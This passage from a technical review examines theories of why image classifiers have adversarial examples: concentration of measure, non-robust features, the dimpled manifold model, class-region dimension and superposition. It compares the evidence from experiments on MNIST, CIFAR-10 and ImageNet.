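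The ReLU network's average distance of 0.18 is within this limit, but its errors are somewhat closer than the limit requires. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes. Whenever errors were common enough to count, the average distance was close to the limit for that error rate. This was true of both the quadratic network and an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters, so the fragility of these networks had little to do with their design.

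For this dataset, the theorem reduces the question of why adversarial examples exist to why the network makes any errors at all. Gilmer and colleagues also inferred that these adversarial examples have no special property that a detector could use. But the limit no longer applies when the error rate is exactly zero, as it was for the quadratic network with 50 million training points. The theorem also does not show whether even closer errors exist off the sphere.

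### Undersampling and codimension

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that the spheres were undersampled and had a codimension of only 1. In their own experiments, they sampled circles and planes densely and varied the codimension.

They are right that the sphere is undersampled. By the same cap calculation, with about 25 million training points on the inner sphere, the nearest one to a new point is typically about 1.2 away. It would take more than 10⁴⁰⁰ training points to have one within 0.15 of every point on the sphere. No dataset could be that large, so the undersampling comes from the sphere's high intrinsic dimension of 499, not from a mistake in the experiment. Real images may be undersampled for the same reason, though to a lesser degree.

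The objection about codimension is more serious. On average, 99.8% of a random perturbation's squared length is tangential to the sphere, whereas for images most of it is normal to the manifold. The theorem also depends on the dimension of the sphere, not that of the space around it, because adding coordinates that are always zero changes no distances on the sphere. At an intrinsic dimension of 26, Pope and colleagues' highest estimate for CIFAR-10, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to the nearest error to about 0.45 of the sphere's radius. The image manifold isn't a sphere, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that ordinary test errors do not imply that tiny on-manifold adversarial perturbations exist if the intrinsic dimension is that low.

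### Data from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaces the sphere, a very special manifold, with the set of images that a generative model produces from k independent standard normal numbers. It assumes that the generator is smooth, meaning that a small change in the k numbers makes only a small change in the image. In the simplest version, the distance between two images is at most a constant L times the distance between the inputs that generated them.

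Isoperimetry now applies to the generator's inputs. If the classifier assigns no class more than half of the generated images, at least 83% of them lie within a distance of 2L of another generated image that receives a different label. If we scale the images to the same average length as the generator's inputs, a typical image has length about √k. With L = 1, a distance of 2L is then about 20% of the image's length for k = 100 and 2% for k = 10,000.

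This theorem applies even to a perfect classifier, because it counts any change in the predicted class. If the image's true class changes too, the result is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that if people are robust to small perturbations, no generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional can describe natural images.

They also proved that, for two accurate classifiers, many perturbations change both answers. This is relevant to the unsolved problem of why attacks transfer between classifiers, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that an attack on one classifier will find one of these perturbations.

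Another of their results compares on-manifold and unrestricted perturbations. Any classifier can be modified to first replace each input with the nearest image the generator can produce. If an attacker moves a generated image by a distance t, the replacement is at most t from the attacked image, and so at most 2t from the original. The modified classifier gives the same answers as before on generated images, so an unrestricted attack on it must move an image at least half as far as an on-manifold attack. If a network's unrestricted perturbations are much less than half as large as its on-manifold ones, the difference comes from how the network behaves off the manifold.

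Fawzi and colleagues measured both distances for images from a generator with k = 100. The values below are 25th percentiles, given as percentages of the average image length. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset and network | On-manifold | Unrestricted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, LeNet | 3.3% | 0.39% | 8 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 3.1% | 1.1% | 3 |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2 |
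| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.48% | 0.023% | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.020% | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.83% | 0.20% | 4 |

The theoretical limits were 36% for SVHN and 10% for CIFAR-10, far above every measured distance. Fawzi and colleagues think the limits are loose because their estimate of the generator's smoothness is conservative.

The ratios support the view that the closest errors lie off the manifold. For the two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, an attacker who could leave the generator's manifold needed a perturbation 20 to 30 times smaller than one who had to stay on it. Adversarial training increased the unrestricted distance tenfold but the on-manifold distance by only 40%, so most of its benefit was off the manifold. But the generator only approximates natural images, so these results don't settle whether real images have on-manifold errors.

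### Concentration of measure

Spheres and normal distributions share a property called concentration of measure. A distribution is concentrated if any set containing at least half of its probability lies within a short distance of nearly all the rest. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) showed in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that this property alone is enough to make errors lie close to most inputs.

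Let c(b) be the largest share of the distribution that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half of the probability. If a classifier's error rate is above c(b), then more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. Otherwise, the inputs farther than b from every error would form a set containing at least half of the probability. Every error would lie farther than b from that set, so the error rate would be at most c(b), which contradicts the assumption.

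The same reasoning applies again to the inputs within b of an error. These now make up more than half of the distribution, so all but a share c(b′) of inputs lie within b + b′ of an error. In many high-dimensional distributions, c(b) falls roughly as exp(−nb²), as *The Price of Robustness* (2026) also explains. A perturbation proportional to 1/√n is then enough to reach an error from most inputs, as on the sphere.

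The proof holds for any classifier with a nonzero error rate, whatever its design, if the data distribution is concentrated under the attacker's distance measure. In the proof, an adversarial example is an input whose predicted label differs from its own true label. For small perturbations of images, this normally agrees with the usual definition. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether natural images are concentrated.

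A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues covers even perfect classifiers but requires a different assumption. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the theorem applies to data in a unit cube and is informative only if no class's probability density becomes too high. Data on a thin manifold violate this condition because all of their probability lies in a region with no volume.

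In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are packed tightly in this way. If a classifier is wrong on at most a share δ of inputs under L2 perturbations of size ε, then at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its probability in a volume of at most Ce^(−nε), where C doesn't exceed the volume of that class's region. Pal and colleagues call this property concentration, but it differs from concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it localisation.

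Localisation alone does not guarantee robustness, because two classes could be concentrated in the same small region. A robust classifier exists if the small regions are far enough apart. Pal and colleagues give an example on a sphere. One class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point, with every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely, and the other class evenly covers the rest of the sphere. A flat cut at the edge of the small region separates the classes. A perturbation of 0.01 can change the classifier's answer for only the outermost 10% of the first class, however many dimensions the sphere has.

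Real images seem to be localised. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared the same images at different resolutions and found that the volume each class occupied shrank exponentially as the resolution rose. This undermines the assumptions behind most of the theorems that adversarial examples are inevitable. But adversarial examples also became easier to find at higher resolutions, and the researchers leave the cause open.

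### Measuring concentration on real images

The theorems would explain why image classifiers are fragile if every possible set of errors had to lie close to most images. Finding one set that matches a real classifier's error rate but lies far from most images would show that they don't have to.

Gilmer and colleagues found such a set for MNIST by cutting the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the images vary most, so that 1% of the images lay beyond it. The average L2 distance from an image to this region was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance from an image to the nearest error was only 1.3, so the errors were much closer to the images than the error rate required.

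Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a systematic search. For L-infinity attacks, they covered dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. They then counted the held-out images that were already in the error region or could be moved into it within the attack budget. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, these made up 8.28% of images, not far below the 10.70% error rate under attack for the robust network of Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 the difference was much larger, and they concluded that concentration could not be the only cause of adversarial vulnerability.

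Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, got much lower estimates of concentration with flat cuts like the one Gilmer and colleagues used. They checked their method on normally distributed data in 784 dimensions, where the region that covers half of the data and expands least grows to cover 84.13% at a budget of one standard deviation. Their method found a region that grew to 84.18%, while the method with boxes found nothing useful. The CIFAR-10 results, all at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, compare with real networks as follows.

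| Classifier or error region | Errors on clean images | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network on RobustBench | 5.22% | 100% |
| Leading network on RobustBench | 6.32% | 26.29% |
| Robust network of Mądry and colleagues | 12.70% | 52.96% |
| Error region from Mahloujifar and colleagues | 14.22% | 29.21% |
| Error region from Prescott and colleagues | 5.22% | 6.28% |

The ordinary network and the region that Prescott and colleagues found have the same clean error rate, but attacks succeed on every image for the network and on 6.28% of images for the region. A better search could only lower that percentage, so concentration of measure accounts for very little of the ordinary network's fragility at this perturbation budget.

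The calculation of 6.28% error under attack assumes a classifier that gives the true label everywhere outside the chosen region, and Prescott and colleagues point out that such a classifier may not be learnable. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that the calculation ignores the labels of the images, so it does not give a realistic limit. A region defined by a flat cut across the data need not resemble the regions where trained networks make mistakes. Taking labels into account could raise the estimate of the lowest achievable error, and some of the remaining gap might then be unavoidable.

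Another reason for the gap is that the theorems limit only how far away errors can be, not how close. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a much closer set of errors on MNIST by cutting the space across a direction in which the images hardly vary. Only 0.01% of the images lay beyond the cut, but the average distance to it was 0.084, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary network. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries work in the same way.

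## The view that the network's features and class regions are the cause

If an ordinary network's errors lie much closer to images than concentration of measure requires, something about training must cause this. Some researchers therefore treat whether an adversarial example is on the manifold as a secondary question. They think a perturbation works because it changes something the network has learned to respond to, wherever the new image lies.

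### Features that predict the class but are easy to reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning f tends to have the same sign as the correct label. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can make that average negative by changing each input within the budget. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour robust features over non-robust ones.

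For example, suppose the inputs have two coordinates and the classes are centred at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with normal scatter that has a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.05 in the second. Classifying by the sign of the first coordinate gives the wrong class for 16% of inputs, and classifying by the sign of the second does so for 2.3%. The most accurate classifier gives the coordinates weights of 1 and 40 and is wrong for 1.3%, but its boundary is only 0.125 from each class centre. A classifier that used only the first coordinate would have its boundary at a distance of 1, so in this example the more robust classifier is less accurate.

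The shortest attack on this classifier runs almost perpendicular to the direction in which the data vary most, so the direction claim is true. But the attack moves the point (1, 0.1) to about (0.997, −0.025), well within the ordinary range of the data. A perturbation can therefore appear to leave the manifold when it actually changes a small but informative property of natural inputs.

### Training on mislabelled images

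To find out whether real perturbations carry such information, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment on CIFAR-10.

1. They trained a network in the ordinary way.
2. They gave each training image a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one on the list, so that every cat became a "deer".
3. They used projected gradient descent, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to make the network assign the image to its target class.
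4. They labelled the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, the result is a picture of a cat with the label "deer".
5. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

They repeated this with a budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a dataset of animal photographs sorted into nine broad groups. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on clean test images.

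| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed targets give stronger evidence, because a network that learned from the visible content would classify every clean cat as a deer and score 0%. The new CIFAR-10 network gave the true class for 43.7% of test images and the next class on the list for only 16.2%, so it must have learned mainly from the perturbations. The patterns that made the first network classify cats as deer must also occur in photographs of real deer, or they would not have helped on clean images.

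Leftover weights would have produced the opposite result. In the earlier example with data at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a classifier that computes x + 10y is fragile because it gives a large weight to y, which carries no information about the class. An attack that reverses its score moves (1, 0) to about (0.98, −0.2), and the experiment would label this point −1. A new linear classifier trained on this point and its mirror image learns a negative weight for x, so it misclassifies both clean points. The result of 43.7% is therefore strong evidence that leftover weights aren't the whole explanation.

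The formal definition doesn't include this distinction, since x + 10y qualifies as a useful non-robust feature even though y tells us nothing about the class. The evidence for informative patterns comes from the experiment, not the definition.

Two checks support this interpretation. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the fixed-target perturbations, the new network gave the true class for only 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%. These perturbations carried little information about the target, so the new network learned from the visible content. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the attacks had added faint traces of ordinary, visible features by training a linear classifier on the perturbed images using only ten provably robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy with random targets, where chance is 10%, so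 visible traces explain part of that result. It reached only 6.8% with fixed targets.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network produced nearly the same activations for both. They gave the altered image the training image's label. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a network with 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.9% accuracy under attack at an L2 budget of 0.5. Ordinary training on the original images gave 0% under attack, and adversarial training gave 70.9%. Changing the data alone therefore provides some robustness, but much less than adversarial training does.

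This account also explains why attacks transfer between networks, which is hard to explain with the off-manifold theories. If the patterns are in the data, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images and found that attacks transferred most often to the designs that learned most from those images.

### A geometric reading of the same result

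Shamir and colleagues explain the experiment with their dimpled manifold model, in which the boundary lies close to the image manifold and dips around individual images. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below each cat and ε above each guacamole. The attack moves the cats down by 2ε, where they are labeled "guacamole", and moves the guacamole up by 2ε, where it is labeled "cat". The second network's boundary must then lie above the lowered cats and below the raised guacamole. If the margin is ε in each case, the boundary is ε below the original cats and ε above the original guacamole, where the first network's was.

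This works only if the second network bends its boundary around the images. In the new training set, everything labelled "cat" is above the manifold and everything labelled "guacamole" is below it. A flat boundary along the manifold would separate them perfectly, but the clean images would then lie on the boundary, and the network would classify them arbitrarily. The geometric reading is incomplete without an explanation of why training would produce the bent boundary instead.

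Shamir and colleagues say their explanation doesn't necessarily contradict the one based on features. Both can be true if real cats and real guacamole already differ slightly in the vertical direction, which would then be like the second coordinate in the example with two scattered classes.

### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fool one network without containing patterns that other networks can use. Each step in constructing a perturbation made the attacked network more likely to give the target class and ten other networks, on average, more likely to give the correct class. The attack still succeeded on the attacked network at least 98.6% of the time.

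Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with these perturbations and with ordinary ones. The L-infinity budget was 8/255. The L2 budget was 2.5, five times what Ilyas and colleagues used.

| Perturbation | Transfers to a new network | New network gives true class | New network gives next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, L-infinity | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
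| Ordinary, L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With the new perturbations, the second network learned almost entirely from the visible content, as the calculation for leftover weights predicts. Ordinary networks therefore have at least two kinds of weakness within the same perturbation budget. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the geometric reading, which has only one vertical direction. Both kinds of perturbation cross the first network's boundary, so the second network should learn equally well from both. The geometric account has to distinguish normal directions that many networks share from those specific to one network.

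In Nakkiran's illustration of the difference, an ordinary attack moves partly along the manifold, where it gains features of the target class, and partly off it in a random direction, while the new attack moves only off the manifold. But the experiment doesn't test this illustration, because the method selects perturbations by their effect on other networks, not by their direction.

A second example shows that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Each image is all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values are near −1 or +1, so a linear classifier can withstand L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.9. When Nakkiran trained a ResNet until it fitted nearly all of the wrong labels too, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer for almost every test image. A ResNet trained for only one pass through the data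 was robust.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claim that fixing every defect in training would still leave the ones that do. They also point out that the new perturbations lost both their ability to transfer between models and their usefulness as training data, which supports the link between transfer and shared features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) recognizes both kinds of example and calls the ones that don't use data features "adversarial bugs".

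### Class regions that fill the space

Salvatore and colleagues study a network's perceptual manifold for class c, which they define as the set of all images x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, for which the network's confidence p(c | x) exceeds 0.9. This set is the part of the class region where the network's confidence is high.

To sample it, they start from a noise image, with each value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They repeatedly change the image in the direction that most increases the network's confidence in c, clipping values to the allowed range, until the confidence passes 0.9. They collect up to a million samples and estimate the dimension in two ways.

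The participation ratio is (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²), where λ₁, …, λₙ are the variances of the samples along their principal axes. The ratio is m if the samples vary equally in m directions and not at all in the rest, and less than m if they vary unequally in those directions.

The nearest-neighbour estimate divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. On a d-dimensional manifold, the share of samples with a ratio above μ is μ^−d, so the ratios are closer to 1 when d is larger. Fitting the curve μ^−d to the measured ratios gives an estimate of d.

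| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Confident region of a standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Confident region of the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

For ImageNet, a standard network's participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had similarly high values, which were as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

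Salvatore and colleagues propose that this is why adversarial examples exist: a region that fills nearly the whole space must pass close to every image. They illustrate the idea with a solid d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in an n-dimensional cube of side 1. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(n − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. Each coordinate of the point and of the ellipsoid's centre has a variance of 1/12, so their difference has a variance of 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in n − d directions, and these contribute (n − d)/6. In the other d directions the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts.

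With semi-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. That is still a distance of about 7, far above the L2 length of 1.74 that the usual L-infinity budget allows. The formula, which treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, gives a squared distance of 11, but even that is a distance of 3.3. High dimension alone doesn't make a region close. For a ball of radius 1 with all 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives 468, not much less than the 512 for a single point. In the toy model, a large region with many dimensions is closer than a low-dimensional one, but still farther away than real adversarial examples are.

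The hypothesis also makes predictions about real networks. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that those with higher robust accuracy tended to have confident regions of lower dimension. As the dimension fell, the squared distance from noise to a confident region rose from close to zero to about 600. In the most robust networks, the few regions with the lowest dimension yielded some samples recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer.

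### How much the dimension estimates show

Strictly speaking, each of these regions is 3,072-dimensional, whether or not the network is robust. A network's confidence changes continuously with its input, so any image with a confidence above 0.9 has a small neighbourhood in which every image is also above 0.9. The dimension estimates describe how a particular set of samples is spread out, which depends on how the samples were made.

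The starting noise strongly affects the participation ratio. A million images of pure uniform noise, with no network involved, would have a participation ratio of 3,072/(1 + 3,072/1,000,000), or about 3,063, which is slightly below 3,072 because a finite sample always contains small chance correlations. The reported value for the standard network is about 3,060. On ImageNet, the same formula gives about 131,000, and the reported value is just over 130,000. The standard network's regions are so close to the starting noise that the samples are still essentially noise when the search stops.

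The dimension and the distance therefore aren't independent measurements. Samples barely move to reach a close region, so they keep the high dimension of the noise, whereas they move a long way to reach a distant one and can lose that high dimension. This alone would produce some of the correlation between dimension and distance.

Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement starting from natural images. The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two sets of distances were strongly correlated across networks, so the result about distance also holds for photographs. They did not report the dimension of the resulting samples. For a standard network it would presumably be about as low as that of natural images, since each photograph would hardly have changed.

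The nearest-neighbour estimates are lower bounds, because reliable estimates need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension. They were still rising at a million samples. The networks kept the same order at every sample size, which supports the ranking but not the individual values.

The correlation between dimension and robustness has exceptions too. One network with 43.2% robust accuracy had participation ratios from 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class, and its samples still looked like noise. A network can therefore become much more robust while some of its regions stay close to the maximum dimension. Since no experiment changed the dimension directly, adversarial training could lower the dimension and improve robustness through separate mechanisms.

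An earlier study with two of the same researchers, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found a correlation in the opposite direction. The researchers searched random flat slices through a training image for an input that the network assigned to a different class with at least 50% confidence. If a search succeeds only once the slice has d* dimensions, that class's region has an effective dimension of n − d*, where n is the number of dimensions of the input space. Similarly, a line and a plane generally meet in three-dimensional space, but two lines do not. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, every class region had an effective dimension above 3,000.

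On this measure, networks with higher-dimensional regions were more accurate and more robust to random noise and image corruptions. Training on more data raised the dimension, and training on random labels lowered it. Fort and colleagues didn't measure robustness to attacks, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other. But a high-dimensional class region can't be a defect in itself if better networks tend to have one. The better-supported finding is that the confident regions of ordinary networks lie very close to almost any input, including noise, while those of robust networks lie farther away.

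### Superposition

Non-robust features and large class regions do not explain what happens inside the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose superposition as the mechanism in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Many researchers think that a network represents each feature as a direction in its space of hidden states. A space with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions, but a network can store more than m features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works because a natural input activates only a few features, so the overlaps cause little interference.

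An attacker can make the interference add up by slightly changing many features, each in the direction that pushes the target feature the same way. Suppose 100 features with directions of length 1 share 20 dimensions. The squared overlaps between one feature and all 100, itself included, add up to at least 100/20 = 5 on average. With a change of fixed L2 size, an attacker can therefore move a typical feature's reading about √5, or 2.2, times as far as if the directions were perpendicular. In a deep network, the errors from one layer can cause further interference in the next.

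Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, using small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These networks use more superposition when features are rarely active, so the researchers could control it by changing how often each feature appeared. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a dip where features were arranged in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. In one comparison, features interfered with each other about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the robust one. In these small networks, there is therefore causal evidence that superposition and robustness affect each other.

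The evidence from a real network, ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, is less direct because nobody can yet measure or adjust its superposition. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. The approximations were more accurate for more robust networks, as expected if those networks used less superposition. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of another explanation, but one possibility is that adversarially trained networks ignore many fine patterns, so their hidden states vary in fewer ways and are easier to approximate.

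They also counted active features in the network's last stage. The average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 under projected gradient descent, but only to 128 under a one-step attack. The larger increase fits the idea that strong attacks exploit interference. However, an autoencoder trained on clean images might need extra features to describe any unfamiliar hidden state, whatever the cause.

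Superposition could reconcile the feature-based view with the off-manifold view. An attack would use features that natural images contain, which would explain why a new network can learn from the perturbations. The combination would be unnatural, because natural images don't activate so many interfering features at once. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found related effects in toy models and in vision transformers, another type of image network, where the arrangement of features helped predict which attacks would transfer. The paper concludes that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, without concluding that it is necessary, and suggests that it may matter most in networks with little spare capacity.

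## Do ordinary perturbations leave the manifold more than random ones would?

The dimpled manifold model predicts that attacks favour directions normal to the data manifold. If attacks exploit learned features instead, there is no particular reason to expect this preference. Researchers have repeatedly found that adversarial perturbations are almost perpendicular to the manifold, but random noise is almost perpendicular too. The difference is usually small, and sometimes the noise is closer to perpendicular, contrary to the off-manifold view.

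### Projecting adversarial images back onto the manifold

For *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and varied six numbers for each drawing: two for position, two for shear, one for scale and one for rotation. Each picture has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so for a given letter and font, the manifold has six dimensions in a 784-dimensional space.

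Stutz and colleagues attacked networks trained on these pictures with projected gradient descent, using an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and stopping as soon as the predicted label changed. For each adversarial picture, they then searched for the six numbers that generate the closest clean picture of the same letter in the same font. The search almost always returned the original picture, so an adversarial picture's distance from the manifold was about equal to the length of the perturbation. They concluded that attacks leave the manifold in an almost orthogonal direction.

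Random noise would give the same result. On average, only 6/784 (0.8%) of the noise's squared length lies along the six tangent directions, so noise moves a picture off a locally flat manifold by 99.6% of its own length.

Stutz and colleagues repeated the measurement on EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, where nobody knows the true generator. They approximated the manifold by a flat subspace through the original image, whose directions came from the 50 nearest neighbours of the adversarial image. Again, the adversarial image's distance from the manifold was about the length of the perturbation. Random noise of the same length would end up about 97% of that length from a 50-dimensional subspace, so even an exactly perpendicular attack would be only 3% farther away.

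These experiments are better evidence for the support claim. Some background pixels in EMNIST are always black, so an image has zero probability if an attack changes them. Random noise in the background has the same effect.

Stutz and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect orthogonal attacks. If the network's loss is constant on the manifold, its gradient there must be exactly normal to the manifold. But a trained network's loss is only close to constant, so its gradient can still point along the manifold. Suppose again that the two classes are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and that all the data lie on the x-axis. A classifier with a score of 10x has a loss of about 0.00005 at both points, yet the gradient of that loss runs exactly along the x-axis. The direction depends on the relative sizes of the gradient's tangential and normal parts, which a low loss doesn't determine.

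### Likelihood under a generative model

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) tested the density claim on CIFAR-10 using a PixelCNN, a network that assigns a probability to each pixel value given the values before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole image. They trained the PixelCNN only on clean images, then attacked a separate classifier, a ResNet, with four methods that could change each value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The PixelCNN assigned systematically lower probabilities to the adversarial images than to clean ones.

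They also tried random noise with the same limit, and it lowered the likelihood too. The ResNet's accuracy was 92% on clean images, 87% on noisy ones, 15% under the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, and 0% under an iterated version. The PixelCNN was especially good at detecting the noise and these two attacks, which all make fairly large changes, and less good at detecting two attacks designed to find smaller perturbations. Likelihood seems to reflect how much an attack disturbs the pixels and to be a poor guide to whether the disturbance will fool a classifier.

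Likelihood has a more basic problem as a measure of what is natural, which is that a model can assign higher likelihood to images unlike those it was trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and tested it on the house numbers of SVHN. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per pixel value and house numbers 2.389, where fewer bits mean a more likely image. Over 3,072 values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model assigned a typical house number about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 test image. PixelCNNs trained on CIFAR-10 also assigned higher likelihood to house numbers.

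Even when a model fits the data distribution exactly, the points of highest density can be unlike typical samples. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, where it is e^1,536 times the density at a typical sample, but practically every sample is about 55 units from the centre. An image can therefore have a high likelihood without resembling the data, and its likelihood may fall only because it has become less smooth.

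Song and colleagues also changed each attacked image, within a small range, to make it more probable under the PixelCNN. This raised the ResNet's accuracy under the strongest attack from 0% to 46%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an attack on the combined system that reduced its accuracy to 9%, which weakens the evidence that low density causes the errors.

### Measuring the tangential part

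Shamir and colleagues explicitly compared adversarial perturbations with random noise. They trained autoencoders with bottlenecks of 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. To find the tangent directions at an image, they encoded it, slightly changed one bottleneck number, decoded the result and recorded how the image changed. They repeated this for each number to get directions that span the estimated tangent space.

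They then attacked the classifiers under the L2 norm and divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its tangential part. They also ran attacks that could move only along the tangent space, and others that could move only perpendicular to it. The table gives the distances these restricted attacks needed, as multiples of the distance an unrestricted attack needed.

| Dataset | Length ratio, random noise | Length ratio, attacks | Distance, tangential only | Distance, normal only |
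|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 6.2 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 1.02 |

The ratio was higher for attacks than for noise only on CIFAR-10, where the average attack was at about 80° to the manifold, compared with 78° for noise. On ImageNet, attacks were slightly less perpendicular than noise, and on MNIST they were much less so. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is different because even a linear classifier can handle it.

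The distances also need a baseline, although they look like much stronger evidence for the off-manifold view. An attacker restricted to the tangent space needs a perturbation about four to six times as long as an unrestricted attacker does, while one who has to avoid the tangent space needs one that is barely longer.

### What to expect from a network indifferent to the manifold

The following calculation, which is not in Shamir and colleagues' paper, assumes that the classifier is approximately linear near the image. Let m be the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score, and let g be the gradient of m. The shortest attack moves directly against g and has length m/|g|. If the attacker can use only tangent directions, the shortest attack moves against g_T, the tangential part of g, and has length m/|g_T|. The restriction therefore multiplies the length by |g|/|g_T|.

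Suppose the trained network's gradient has no particular orientation relative to the manifold. The ratio |g|/|g_T| is then about √(n/k), as for a random vector. The expected multiples are 7 for MNIST, 4.9 for CIFAR-10 and 6.5 for ImageNet. Shamir and colleagues measured 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7. Restricting an attack to normal directions should multiply the distance by 1/√(1 − k/n), which is between 1.01 and 1.02 for all three datasets. The measured values were 1.01 to 1.03.

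The same reasoning applies to their finding that the tangential part of a perturbation produced only 8% of its effect on the scores for MNIST, 4% for CIFAR-10 and 2% for ImageNet. They inferred that networks mainly use off-manifold directions to change the answer. If the gradient were randomly oriented, the expected share would be k/n, which is 2.0% for MNIST, 4.2% for CIFAR-10 and 2.4% for ImageNet. The tangential part therefore had about as much effect as expected by chance on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and about four times as much on MNIST.

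The distances and the length ratios are also not independent evidence. In a linear classifier, the perturbation points along the gradient, so its length ratio is also |g|/|g_T|. The two measurements should therefore agree whichever way the gradient points, and they do: 3.68 and 3.6 for MNIST, 5.59 and 6.2 for CIFAR-10, and 5.5 and 5.7 for ImageNet.

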